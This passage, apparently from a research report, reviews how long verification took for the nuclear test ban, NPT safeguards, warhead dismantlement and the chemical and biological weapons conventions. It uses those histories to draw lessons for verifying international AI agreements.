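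Formal negotiations on the CTBT started in January 1994. India blocked the final text in Geneva, so supporters of the treaty took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed that day. In those two years and eight months, the negotiators agreed on a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories and listed the stations in an annex.

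The Group of Scientific Experts had worked only on seismology, which covers 170 of the stations. Three other types of station entered the design during the negotiations: infrasound, which detects very low-frequency sound in the air; hydroacoustic, which detects sound in the oceans; and radionuclide, which collects radioactive particles and gases.

The hardest part was detecting radioactive xenon, a noble gas that can seep out of an underground explosion when the rock traps everything else. Xenon can show that an explosion was nuclear, which a seismometer cannot do. Engineers were still developing and testing suitable automatic equipment years after 1996. At the end of 2025, 26 of the 40 planned noble gas systems (65%) had passed certification, compared with 91% of all monitoring stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

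### Building the monitoring system after 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) will not legally exist until the treaty enters into force. The body that uses the name today is its preparatory commission, which the signatories established in November 1996. The commission's secretariat started work in Vienna in March 1997, less than six months after the treaty opened for signature. The commission must have the verification regime ready for use on the day the treaty enters into force, and it has now been preparing for 30 years. It also promotes ratification.

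The CTBTO certified its first monitoring facilities in 2000 and progressed quickly in the years that followed, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. A facility is certified when it meets all the technical requirements. The 300th of the 337 facilities was certified in 2019, an average of about 16 a year. The pace then fell to about one a year. *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, a CTBTO press release carried by Scoop, gives a total of 307 in November 2025, and the annual report gives the same total for the end of that year, with 293 stations and 14 laboratories. One more station was certified in October 2026, which makes 308 if nothing else changed during the year.

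Money and engineering do not fully explain why only eight facilities were added in seven years. The remaining facilities pose the most difficult logistical and political problems. At the end of 2025, eight stations were built and awaiting certification, two were under construction, five were in initial contract talks, and work had not started on 13. CTBTO (2025) reported some progress in countries where there had been little or none, which it credited to political agreements and outreach.

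The infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica shows what a difficult site involves. A team from the University of Alaska Fairbanks spent several years designing it, buying equipment and arranging transport. According to the university's *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026), about eight tons of supplies went by cargo vessel from the Falkland Islands, while the installation team crossed the Drake Passage on a sailing boat. The station had to run on solar power and batteries, use half the power of other sites, and be online 98% of the time. Installation took 20 days. The station began sending data in March 2026 but wasn't certified until 5 October, about seven months later.

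Older stations wear out before the last ones are finished. In 2025 CTBTO was working on or had completed 62 projects to replace or rebuild equipment at certified stations. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified, but one at Diego Garcia had a damaged undersea cable, and CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* announced full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time only in 2026. A network of this size may never have every part working at once, so full operation is a poor endpoint for measuring how long it took to set up.

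### What the unfinished network could detect

North Korea's nuclear tests provide the best evidence of what the network could do before it was complete. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* notes that the network detected all six tests the country announced between 2006 and 2017. The first, in October 2006, was the smallest, with a yield of less than a kiloton. The network was much less complete than it is now, but 22 of its seismic stations recorded the explosion, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected xenon consistent with it. Ninety-four seismic stations recorded the third test, in 2013.

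These detections show that the equipment and the analysts could find a small explosion without the full set of stations. When about 85% of the facilities were certified, EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* described that share as enough for the network's main function. Baker finds no known major failure in the network's record. The detections do not show how well the network would catch a government trying to hide a test, because North Korea announced the first test in advance and wanted the world to know it had succeeded.

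The network can also show that a suspicious event was not a test. In October 2024, two earthquakes in Iran's Semnan province set off rumours of a nuclear test. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told Chaitanya in *'Global N-monitoring system transparent'* that 25 seismic stations had recorded the tremors and that the tremors matched earlier earthquakes in the region. Signatories receive this data even though the treaty is not in force.

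The monitoring network was originally meant to detect explosions of 1,000 tons of TNT or more anywhere in the world. It can now detect 500 tons, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima yield, Floyd told Chernenko in the interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*. He expects this threshold to fall but says it will never reach zero, and the treaty bans explosions of any size. Below 500 tons, the treaty relies on confidence-building measures, consultation between governments and on-site inspection, none of which is available until the treaty enters into force.

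The United States has accused China of testing in secret, which China denies. If the alleged explosions were small enough, the monitoring network could neither confirm nor disprove the accusation, and nobody has the right to send inspectors.

### On-site inspections still in rehearsal

The CTBT enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga joined in July 2026 and brought the number of parties to 179, but it is not one of the 44.

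Ratification has had little effect on the building of stations. Russia finished the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, shortly after it revoked its ratification, and still sends the data to Vienna. The United States has never ratified the treaty, but the Antarctic station completed its share of the network. A host country can let the commission install instruments at any time, but inspectors have to enter the territory of a state under suspicion. After entry into force, a state would request an inspection and the organisation's Executive Council would have to approve it, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

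Until then the commission can only practise. It has held three full-scale exercises in 30 years, in Kazakhstan in 2008, in Jordan in 2014 and in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). About 250 experts took part in Namibia, with 150 tonnes of equipment. Organisers planted clues in the desert, and one team played the inspectors while another played the inspected state. Sri Lanka was due to host this exercise but withdrew in early 2025, so the commission had to move and postpone it.

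Inspection would not be fully ready even if the nine states ratified tomorrow. Governments are still drafting the manual that inspectors would follow. At the end of 2025, a new instrument for measuring argon-37, a radioactive gas that an underground nuclear explosion produces in the surrounding rock, was a prototype in its design phase. The commission has 140 trained stand-in inspectors and another 96 in training. The 180 days between the last ratification and entry into force would give it time to finish some of the work, but governments have had little reason to settle their last disagreements over the manual because it can't be used until the treaty is in force.

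### Three starting dates

The CTBT can be an example of fast or extremely slow verification, depending on where the count begins. The table subtracts calendar years.

| Milestone | Year | Years from 1976 (scientific work) | Years from 1994 (formal talks) | Years from 1996 (signature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty opens for signature | 1996 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| First facilities certified | 2000 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
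| First North Korean test detected | 2006 | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| 300 of 337 facilities certified | 2019 | 43 | 25 | 23 |
| About 308 facilities certified | 2026 | 50 | 32 | 30 |
| On-site inspections available | Not yet | More than 50 | More than 32 | More than 30 |

The treaty is weaker support for Guest's assumption than it looks if we count from 1994. The negotiators agreed on a detailed verification system in under three years, but they took over a seismic design that others had been improving since 1976. The noble gas equipment had no comparable head start, and much of its development came after signature.

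Counting from 1976, by contrast, overstates the time needed. The Group of Scientific Experts met for a few weeks a year, and for much of the time no government was in a hurry for its results. A well-funded programme with a deadline could surely have done the same work in much less than 18 years. It would still have needed time to run a trial, learn from it and build the next version, and two years and eight months looks too short to do that three times.

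Signature is the right starting point for estimating how long construction takes. The commission certified its first stations about four years after signature, and within ten years the network could detect a test of less than a kiloton in North Korea. Those figures are more useful for forecasting when verification becomes useful than the 30 years the network has been incomplete. They apply only where the scientific work is already done by the time governments sign. If nobody has started on the measurement problem, the forecast should count from the equivalent of 1976 and be shortened to allow for the years the scientists spent waiting for the diplomats.

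## Nuclear safeguards: agreements that had to follow the treaty

When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force on 5 March 1970, most of its verification rules were still unwritten. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and the others promise never to acquire them. To check that promise, each state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting checks on its nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body founded in 1957, carries them out. The treaty contains no inspection rules, and Article III requires each of these states to negotiate a separate agreement with the IAEA.

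The United States and the Soviet Union left Article III, on safeguards, blank in their joint draft of August 1967 because the negotiators found the subject so difficult. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that year to rules that applied only to states without nuclear weapons. They feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while their American and British competitors were exempt. The European states were also already inspected by Euratom, the Community's nuclear organisation, and didn't want a second set of inspectors.

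The final treaty specifies who must accept safeguards and on what material, and it sets deadlines for settling the rest in agreements with the IAEA. Under Article III.4 (text reproduced in International Peace Institute, 2010), talks had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and each agreement had to enter into force within 18 months of the start of its talks. For the original members, the latest date was 1 March 1972. A state that joined later had to begin talks by the day it deposited its ratification. The treaty set no penalty for missing either deadline.

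### A model agreement in ten months

In April 1970 the IAEA's governing board set up a committee to draft a model agreement that every state could use. Delegations from about 50 states began meeting in June and finished in March 1971, and the board approved the text a month later. The model, INFCIRC/153, has 116 paragraphs and left individual states little to negotiate.

The committee could work this fast because it started from existing rules. The IAEA had first adopted safeguards for small reactors in 1961 and replaced them with a broader system in 1965. The text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) includes extensions from 1966 and 1968 covering plants that process and manufacture nuclear fuel. Euratom had also been inspecting plants in Western Europe for about a decade.

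From this experience the committee took its central method, which resembles the audit of a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 50, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure only 88, they have to decide whether the missing two kilograms are a measurement error or a theft. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so the measurements need to be accurate enough to reveal a loss of that size. Inspectors use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits.

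The older IAEA safeguards system covered particular plants and shipments, often because a supplier had demanded it. INFCIRC/153 extended safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In return, the industrial states won limits on routine inspections, which concentrate on agreed "strategic points" where material can be measured as it flows through a plant. West Germany had pressed for this approach, which relied on instruments as far as possible and gave inspectors less reason to walk around the rest of the plant.

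Once an agreement enters into force, the state has about a month to send the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material. The model sets a target of 90 days for agreeing on the detailed arrangements, including those for each plant. The sequence from the committee's first meeting to the first inspections in a cooperative state could take about two years.

This partly supports Guest's argument that motivated governments can settle verification rules quickly. But the NPT's negotiators concluded the treaty in 1968 by putting off that task. The rules were settled quickly only afterwards, when an established agency had existing rules to adapt and a deadline to meet.

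### What the model left out

If a state builds a secret enrichment plant and feeds it with uranium it never reported, its declared accounts still balance, so an audit of those accounts will not reveal the plant.

The IAEA's formal responsibility was wider. INFCIRC/153 gives the agency both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The agency could also request a special inspection at other locations if it found the state's information inadequate. But it had no satellites and no regular supply of intelligence, so it rarely had grounds to name a suspicious building. For two decades it did not use special inspections to search for secret sites.

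Leaving out searches for undeclared sites was a reasonable choice in 1970. Most civil nuclear material outside the nuclear-armed states was in advanced economies such as West Germany and Japan, and delegations worried mainly that a government might divert some of it to a bomb. A complete secret nuclear industry would have been expensive, and American or Soviet intelligence seemed likely to notice it. The states that would be inspected also had good reason to resist such searches.

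Baker finds that the resulting system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. The ten months it took to write INFCIRC/153 were therefore spent designing an audit of declared material, and are little guide to how long it takes to design a search for hidden material.

### Which states met the deadline

The table gives the commonly cited dates for states whose nuclear industries differed widely in size. The last column measures time from the day the state joined the NPT, or from March 1970 if it joined earlier.

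| State | Joined the NPT | Safeguards agreement in force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | February 1969 | February 1972 | 23 months |
| Iraq | October 1969 | February 1972 | 24 months |
| Iran | February 1970 | May 1974 | 50 months |
| West Germany, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands, Luxembourg | May 1975 | February 1977 | 22 months |
| Japan | June 1976 | December 1977 | 18 months |
| North Korea | December 1985 | April 1992 | 6 years 4 months |
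| South Africa | July 1991 | September 1991 | 2 months |
| Timor-Leste | May 2003 | September 2024 | 21 years 4 months |

Finland was the first state to bring an agreement under the model into force, three weeks before the deadline. Iran, also a member from the start, was more than two years late. Its agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*.

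The figures for Western Europe and Japan understate the delay, because these states did not join the treaty until they were satisfied with the inspection terms. The European states signed their agreement in April 1973, and the IAEA published it that September in *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of* (1973). It allowed the IAEA to use Euratom's inspections instead of duplicating them all. The five governments in the table still took two more years to ratify the NPT. Japan waited for terms as favourable as Euratom's. Comprehensive safeguards took nearly seven years from March 1970 to reach the main industrial states of Western Europe, and almost eight to reach Japan.

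To answer the complaint about unequal treatment, President Johnson offered in December 1967 to accept IAEA safeguards on US civil plants. The United States and the IAEA signed an agreement in November 1977, and it entered into force in December 1980, 13 years after the offer.

North Korea's delay was more serious. The IAEA first sent it the wrong type of agreement, which used up much of the original 18 months. North Korea then made its acceptance conditional on the United States removing its nuclear weapons from South Korea. Inspectors arrived in 1992, and within months their samples showed that the country had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. They might have found this years earlier if the agreement had been on time.

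South Africa took only two months to conclude its safeguards agreement. It had secretly dismantled its nuclear weapons before joining the treaty and wanted international acceptance, and by 1991 the standard text was 20 years old. A government can accept verification this quickly when others have already designed it. The two months do not include the inspectors' later work of reconstructing how much highly enriched uranium the country had produced over many years.

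Most of the longest delays have involved states with little or no nuclear material, where neither the government nor the IAEA had much reason to hurry. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* counted eight non-nuclear members without a comprehensive agreement in September 2021. The number fell to five at the end of 2022 (IAEA, 2023) and four at the end of 2023 (IAEA, 2024). The three remaining at the end of 2024 were Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists them together with South Sudan, which has not joined the NPT. Guinea and Somalia brought their agreements into force in 2026, according to the Australian Embassy, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

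Equatorial Guinea, which joined the NPT in 1984, is the remaining state without a safeguards agreement in force, unless it has acted since June 2026. The IAEA's board has approved its agreement. An average such as Guest's 9.4 years can reflect the low priority small states give such agreements more than the difficulty of verification.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the repair

Iraq met the original deadline, and its agreement entered into force on 29 February 1972. Inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year during the 1980s and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those the IAEA had been inspecting.

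The discovery persuaded governments to strengthen a system that most had considered good enough. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could use special inspections to look for undeclared material, and it required states to report new plants at the design stage. The next year the agency requested a special inspection at two sites in North Korea, based partly on American satellite photographs. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency had the right to search but no practical way to exercise it against a government willing to accept the consequences of refusing.

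In late 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, named for its goal of producing a stronger system within two years, in time for the 1995 NPT conference. Its staff sorted possible measures into those the agency could adopt under existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority. They tested some of the measures in field trials with volunteer states. In one method, inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, where analysts can identify microscopic particles of enriched uranium or plutonium. These particles settle in and around a building and are hard to remove completely, so they can reveal work the state never declared.

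The IAEA began to apply the first group of measures in 1995. The second group needed another treaty text, which a committee of the board negotiated between July 1996 and April 1997. The board approved this text, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq. As in 1970, the formal drafting took less than a year. Most of the six years were spent agreeing that new powers were necessary, testing the methods, and finding out what existing law already allowed.

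Under an Additional Protocol, a state declares its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, its manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on its nuclear sites, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site, and can take environmental samples there. They still have no right to search wherever they like, but they can compare many kinds of information, and a state hiding a secret programme has to keep all of it consistent.

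The protocol is voluntary, and states adopted it slowly. The dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) give these yearly counts.

| Years | Protocols entering into force in each year | Total at the end of the last year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 1, 4, 3, 3 | 11 |
| 2001–2004 | 5, 3, 9, 23 | 51 |
| 2005–2008 | 8, 8, 11, 5 | 83 |
| 2009–2012 | 8, 11, 10, 5 | 117 |
| 2013–2016 | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 127 |
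| 2017–2020 | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 136 |
| 2021–2024 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 143 |

Half of the 143 protocols were in force by 2007, ten years after the model protocol. The counts somewhat understate early progress because several eastern European states had their own protocols before they joined Euratom's. Britain's 2020 protocol also replaced an earlier one when the country left the European Union.

The jump in 2004 came from 14 European Union states, which had signed their protocols in September 1998 and brought them into force together on 30 April 2004. Each had to complete its own procedures, and the slowest held up the rest. The United States took even longer, from June 1998 to January 2009. About thirty other states brought their protocols into force on the day they signed, which shows that the text itself caused little delay where a government had few nuclear plants and no long domestic procedure.

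Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia are not on the list. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that a proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would permit inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Violations are least likely at those sites.

### A regime can exist without being adequate

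A forecast of when verification will be "in place" can mean several things. NPT safeguards existed by early 1972, when the first agreements under INFCIRC/153 entered into force and inspectors could begin work. But in Iraq they failed UNIDIR's test of adequacy, timely detection, for years while every routine inspection went ahead as planned.

States with very little nuclear material may sign a small quantities protocol. The original version suspended both the state's duty to send an initial report and the IAEA's right to carry out verification there. The IAEA's board decided to revise it in 2005, but 13 states still used the old version in June 2025, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency said it could no longer draw any safeguards conclusion for them. All 13 are among the 191 states with safeguards agreements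 in force.

Verification can also stop being adequate after it has worked. Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement remains in force, but the head of the IAEA (2026) reported in June that inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the sites damaged in the military attacks of June 2025, and could not account for 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021, but never brought it into force.

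Even where a state accepts the protocol and cooperates, inspectors need years to look for signs of secret work. The IAEA's most favourable finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all of a state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency must find that the state's accounts are correct and also find no sign of undeclared material or activities. By June 2026 it had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026). Almost half of these states therefore lacked the conclusion that the protocol was designed to make possible, 29 years after the model protocol, although an unfinished evaluation is not an accusation.

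The agency is also still refining how it decides where to look. For each state, its analysts work out the possible routes to enough material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They classify a route as near term if the state could complete it within two years, medium term if it would need two to five, and long term if it would need more. Shorter routes and those that use the most sensitive material receive more inspections. This applies UNIDIR's test, because the time available for detection depends on how quickly the state could finish. A project to make the method consistent ran from 2019 to 2023, and by June 2025 the IAEA had applied the refined method to 45 states.

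Baker finds no known major failure of comprehensive safeguards combined with an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because there may be failures that nobody has discovered, and the states most likely to cheat can decline the protocol. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The safeguards then in force had missed that work, and Iran had not signed an Additional Protocol at the time.

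The NPT shows both the benefit and the risk of Baker's advice to start AI verification with a limited system and close its gaps later. Without INFCIRC/153, there would have been no inspectors, measurements or legal framework to build on in 1991. But closing its largest gap, undeclared sites, took six years of work on a new text, and then another decade before even half of the present protocols were in force. A first AI agreement that covered only declared data centres could start quickly and leave the same gap. It would be safer to write the power to investigate undeclared data centres into the original agreement, while states still want something in exchange.

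### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Work on warheads met a different problem, because engineers made real progress on verification but governments never used it. In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. Both countries had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than their smaller arsenals needed, and they wanted the IAEA to confirm that none of the surplus returned to weapons. Some of this material was still in weapon components, and an ordinary safeguards inspection would have measured their shape, exact mass and composition, all of which were secret.

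The three parties' solution was to check only whether an object in a closed container had certain agreed properties. For plutonium, instruments would test whether any was present, whether its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether its mass exceeded a set minimum. Detectors would feed the measurements to a computer behind an information barrier, a combination of hardware and procedures that keeps the raw data from the inspectors. The inspectors would see a green light if the object passed a test and a red one if it failed.

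The barrier is hard for either side to trust. The host country must be sure that the machine cannot leak or store secrets, so it wants to build the machine, or at least control it after use. The inspectors want to examine the machine to be sure that it does not show green for everything. But once it has measured a secret object, they may no longer be allowed to examine it. Specialists had to design components simple enough for both sides to inspect, and rules about who could touch each part and when.

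American and Russian laboratories built and demonstrated prototypes, and lawyers drafted a model agreement. In September 2002 the three parties declared that the working group had completed its task, but nobody signed an agreement based on the model. The presidents who had supported the project had left office, and the new governments in Washington and Moscow had little interest in it. The parties also hadn't settled how much material each country would submit, for how long, or who would pay for the inspections. Russian scientists demonstrated a later version of the plutonium instrument in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended.

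The initiative probably came within a few years of a working system. In 2002, each instrument still needed approval for use with real weapon components at a particular site. The initiative was stopped for political reasons before anyone could learn from that work whether the remaining technical problems were serious.

Confirming that an object is a complete, genuine warhead is harder still, and research on it is much older. In a 1967 field exercise, American inspectors watched the dismantling of real and fake nuclear weapons under different degrees of access. With little access they could not reliably tell which were real, but more access exposed classified information, a trade-off that every later project has also faced.

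Britain and Norway began joint work on verifying warhead dismantlement in 2007. In their exercises, Norway played a nuclear-armed state, and a radioactive cobalt source replaced the warhead's plutonium so that a country without nuclear weapons could take part without learning how to build one. Since 2014, a partnership of more than 25 states has studied how inspectors could follow a warhead through dismantlement.

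Physicists at Princeton proposed a way in 2014 to avoid recording the secret at all. The inspectors first need a reference warhead that they accept as genuine. The host knows how many neutrons each detector will count when a beam passes through it. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count:

starting count = N − expected count for the reference warhead

Here N is a number that both sides know. The detector then adds the neutrons that pass through the object under test. If that object matches the reference, every detector's total equals N, within normal statistical variation, and the inspectors learn nothing about the object's design. If it differs, some detectors give a different total.

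A cheating host could try to choose starting counts that make a fake look right. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the test object. Counts adjusted to suit the fake have a one in two chance of being used on the reference warhead, where they produce the wrong total. Over five independent rounds, a cheat would have a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of escaping detection.

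The Princeton group reported a successful experiment in 2016, but the experiment compared arrangements of metal cubes, not warheads. The method also requires inspectors to have a genuine warhead for comparison. They might obtain one by choosing a missile at random from those on active duty, but a government would first have to let them choose the missile and follow its warhead to the test.

No arms control treaty, including the missile treaties, has required this kind of check. Without such a treaty, researchers do not know which warheads they must verify, how close inspectors may get to them, or what error rate governments will tolerate. They can build prototypes and run exercises, but they cannot finish a procedure that two rivals will accept for use on their own weapons.

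The scientists who prepared for the nuclear test ban also worked for years without a treaty, but they could test their methods on earthquakes and publish the results. Warhead researchers depend on weapons laboratories for access and permission. AI verification could be an intermediate case. Engineers can develop most of the necessary methods, and try to defeat them, on ordinary chips and small models without a rival government's help, but they would need its cooperation to run the same equipment in one of its most valuable data centres.

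## The chemical and biological weapons conventions

In 1968 governments still discussed chemical and biological weapons as a single problem, but they ended up with two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, has about 100, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Ordinary factories and laboratories can make both kinds of weapon, so the obstacles to verification are similar. Comparing the treaties helps to separate the time diplomats and scientists spent working out how to check compliance from the time they spent getting governments to consent to the checks.

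### Why the biological ban had no inspectors

Britain proposed in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons first, because a ban on them looked easier. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, after a review found that they added little for a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons in March 1971, and the delegations had a text six months later.

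That text did not provide for inspections, partly because the Soviet Union did not then accept foreign inspectors on its territory for any weapon. Nobody had a convincing inspection method either. Nuclear inspectors can compare a plant's opening and closing stocks of plutonium, but this method does not work for bacteria because they multiply. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity from one vial within weeks, using the same equipment that makes vaccines, and then sterilise the tank. The United States had already decided to give up its weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so it had less reason than usual to insist on verifying Soviet compliance.

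Under the BWC, a state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. No state made a formal complaint until 2022, when Russia accused the United States over laboratories in Ukraine but did not win enough votes for an inquiry.

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after it signed the treaty. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no other country had the right to inspect the plant. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that it took defectors to expose the programme. The first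 important defector left in 1989, 17 years after the treaty was opened for signature.

### Twelve years of talks on chemical weapons

The BWC obliged its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. According to *Genesis and Historical Development*, by India's National Authority for the CWC, a US–Soviet working group came up with several of the ideas behind the later treaty, including controls on precursors (the ingredients of chemical weapons), a permanent secretariat, and routine and challenge inspections. In 1980 the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva set up its own working group on a convention.

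In a challenge inspection, one state names a suspicious site in another, declared or not, and inspectors go there at short notice. Cooper, who advised the British delegation, writes in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that diplomats first thought of this as a dramatic last resort. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush brought a draft treaty to Geneva that would have given inspectors very wide access, with no right of refusal. Critics suspected that the United States was counting on the Soviet Union to refuse the proposal, but the Soviet Union accepted it in August 1987. American agencies then had to consider having Soviet inspectors inside their most secret buildings, and by 1991 the United States was proposing a weaker version.

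Governments also came to value the weapons less. The Arms Control Association's *Three Decades of Chemical Weapons Elimination* describes American and Soviet stockpiles that were leaking, corroding and of little use on a battlefield. Iraq's chemical attacks on the Kurds in 1988, which killed more than 5,000 civilians, added urgency to the talks. But the United States wanted to keep a small stockpile until every state with chemical weapons had joined the convention, and to reserve the right to retaliate in kind. Bush, by then president, dropped both conditions in May 1991. The delegations finished the text 16 months later, in September 1992.

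Chemists had been ready for longer. In 1988 Finland's delegate gave the Conference on Disarmament her country's thirteenth report on how to take and analyse samples for verification (Conference on Disarmament, 1988). The twelve years of talks are therefore a poor estimate of how long verification took to design. Negotiators spent much of that time waiting for the Soviet Union to accept inspectors and the United States to accept a complete ban.

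### What the trial inspections changed

Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) examined the skills, people and equipment that an inspectorate would need, and found these resources hard to quantify without trial inspections of existing plants.

Governments began running these trial inspections in 1988, mostly at commercial plants in their own countries. Officials acted as inspectors, and company managers tried to protect their trade secrets. Well over a dozen countries took part. A document list from the Conference on Disarmament includes Egypt's report on its trial and France's report on its second.

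The trials suggested that inspectors could usually confirm what a plant was making from its records, its equipment and a few samples, without learning the details of the process. Inspections depended heavily on preparation, because inspectors needed to know the plant's layout and safety rules in advance. Plants that switched between products were harder to check. The final treaty provides for facility agreements, which set out the inspection arrangements for individual sites, and has a separate annex on protecting confidential information.

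Britain also practised challenge inspections at its own military sites, including sensitive ones. These exercises helped develop managed access, the compromise that made challenge inspection acceptable. Under managed access, the host may cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors enter only some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way.

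The agreed timetable is slower than "anytime, anywhere" inspection. A state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. It then has 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site and can keep them outside until 108 hours (four and a half days) after their arrival. In that time, a government could remove documents and perhaps some drums of chemicals, but removing every trace of nerve agent from a production line would be much harder.

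No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The trials could solve the problem of secrecy, but not governments' unwillingness to accuse one another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states do not use challenge inspections against a violator that a great power protects.

### Preparing the OPCW, 1993–1997

The CWC opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed within three days. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) calls it the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated. A preparatory commission opened its first session in The Hague on 8 February (Stock, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*). Governments later set up a similar commission for the nuclear test ban.

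The Chemical Weapons Convention could not enter into force until 180 days after the 65th ratification, and not before January 1995. The OPCW Preparatory Commission therefore planned its work in two phases. According to its *Final Report* (1997), it had 123 authorised staff while it waited for ratifications. The 65th ratification would release a further budget and another 106 posts.

In December 1993 the secretariat of the OPCW Preparatory Commission warned the commission that an early start would strain its resources, especially for testing equipment, setting up a laboratory and training inspectors. It got more time than it expected. Hungary did not deposit the 65th ratification until 31 October 1996, so the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, 27 months after the earliest possible date. The laboratory and equipment store opened in September 1996, so under the fastest schedule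 inspectors would probably have started without them.

The organisation grew quickly once the second phase began. A total of 148 trainee inspectors started their course in January 1997, and by mid-April the commission had filled 175 of its 229 authorised posts.

Equipment took longer to prepare. Inspectors may bring only approved instruments, since the host country wants to be sure that they don't collect more than they should. Expert groups wrote technical specifications, the secretariat checked each purchase against them, and several governments tested the major items. The commission bought about 15,000 items, and trainees were using three-quarters of them by April 1997. It also adopted tests for laboratories that wanted to analyse samples and began building a database for identifying chemicals, using software from Finland.

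After four years, the delegations had still not agreed on the list of approved equipment, one of more than 50 unresolved matters in the commission's final report. The commission had 162 member states by the end and took every decision by consensus. It still lacked agreed procedures for challenge inspections and for investigating alleged use, and it had not settled whether the rules should cover plants that process castor beans, the source of the poison ricin. The unresolved matters also included the need for "a clear understanding of what is considered a chemical weapon".

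A few of these matters were technical, such as how to measure whether a weapon had been completely destroyed. But many concerned money, secrecy or legal responsibility, which more laboratory work would not have settled.

### The first inspections

Inspectors started work in June 1997, about five weeks after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, and carried out more than a hundred inspections by the end of the year. A working group of the preparatory commission had recommended starting with the declared weapons and the plants that had made them, which eased the early workload. The OPCW opened a new inspector training programme in January 1998 and in July announced an "exponential increase" in the number of inspectors.

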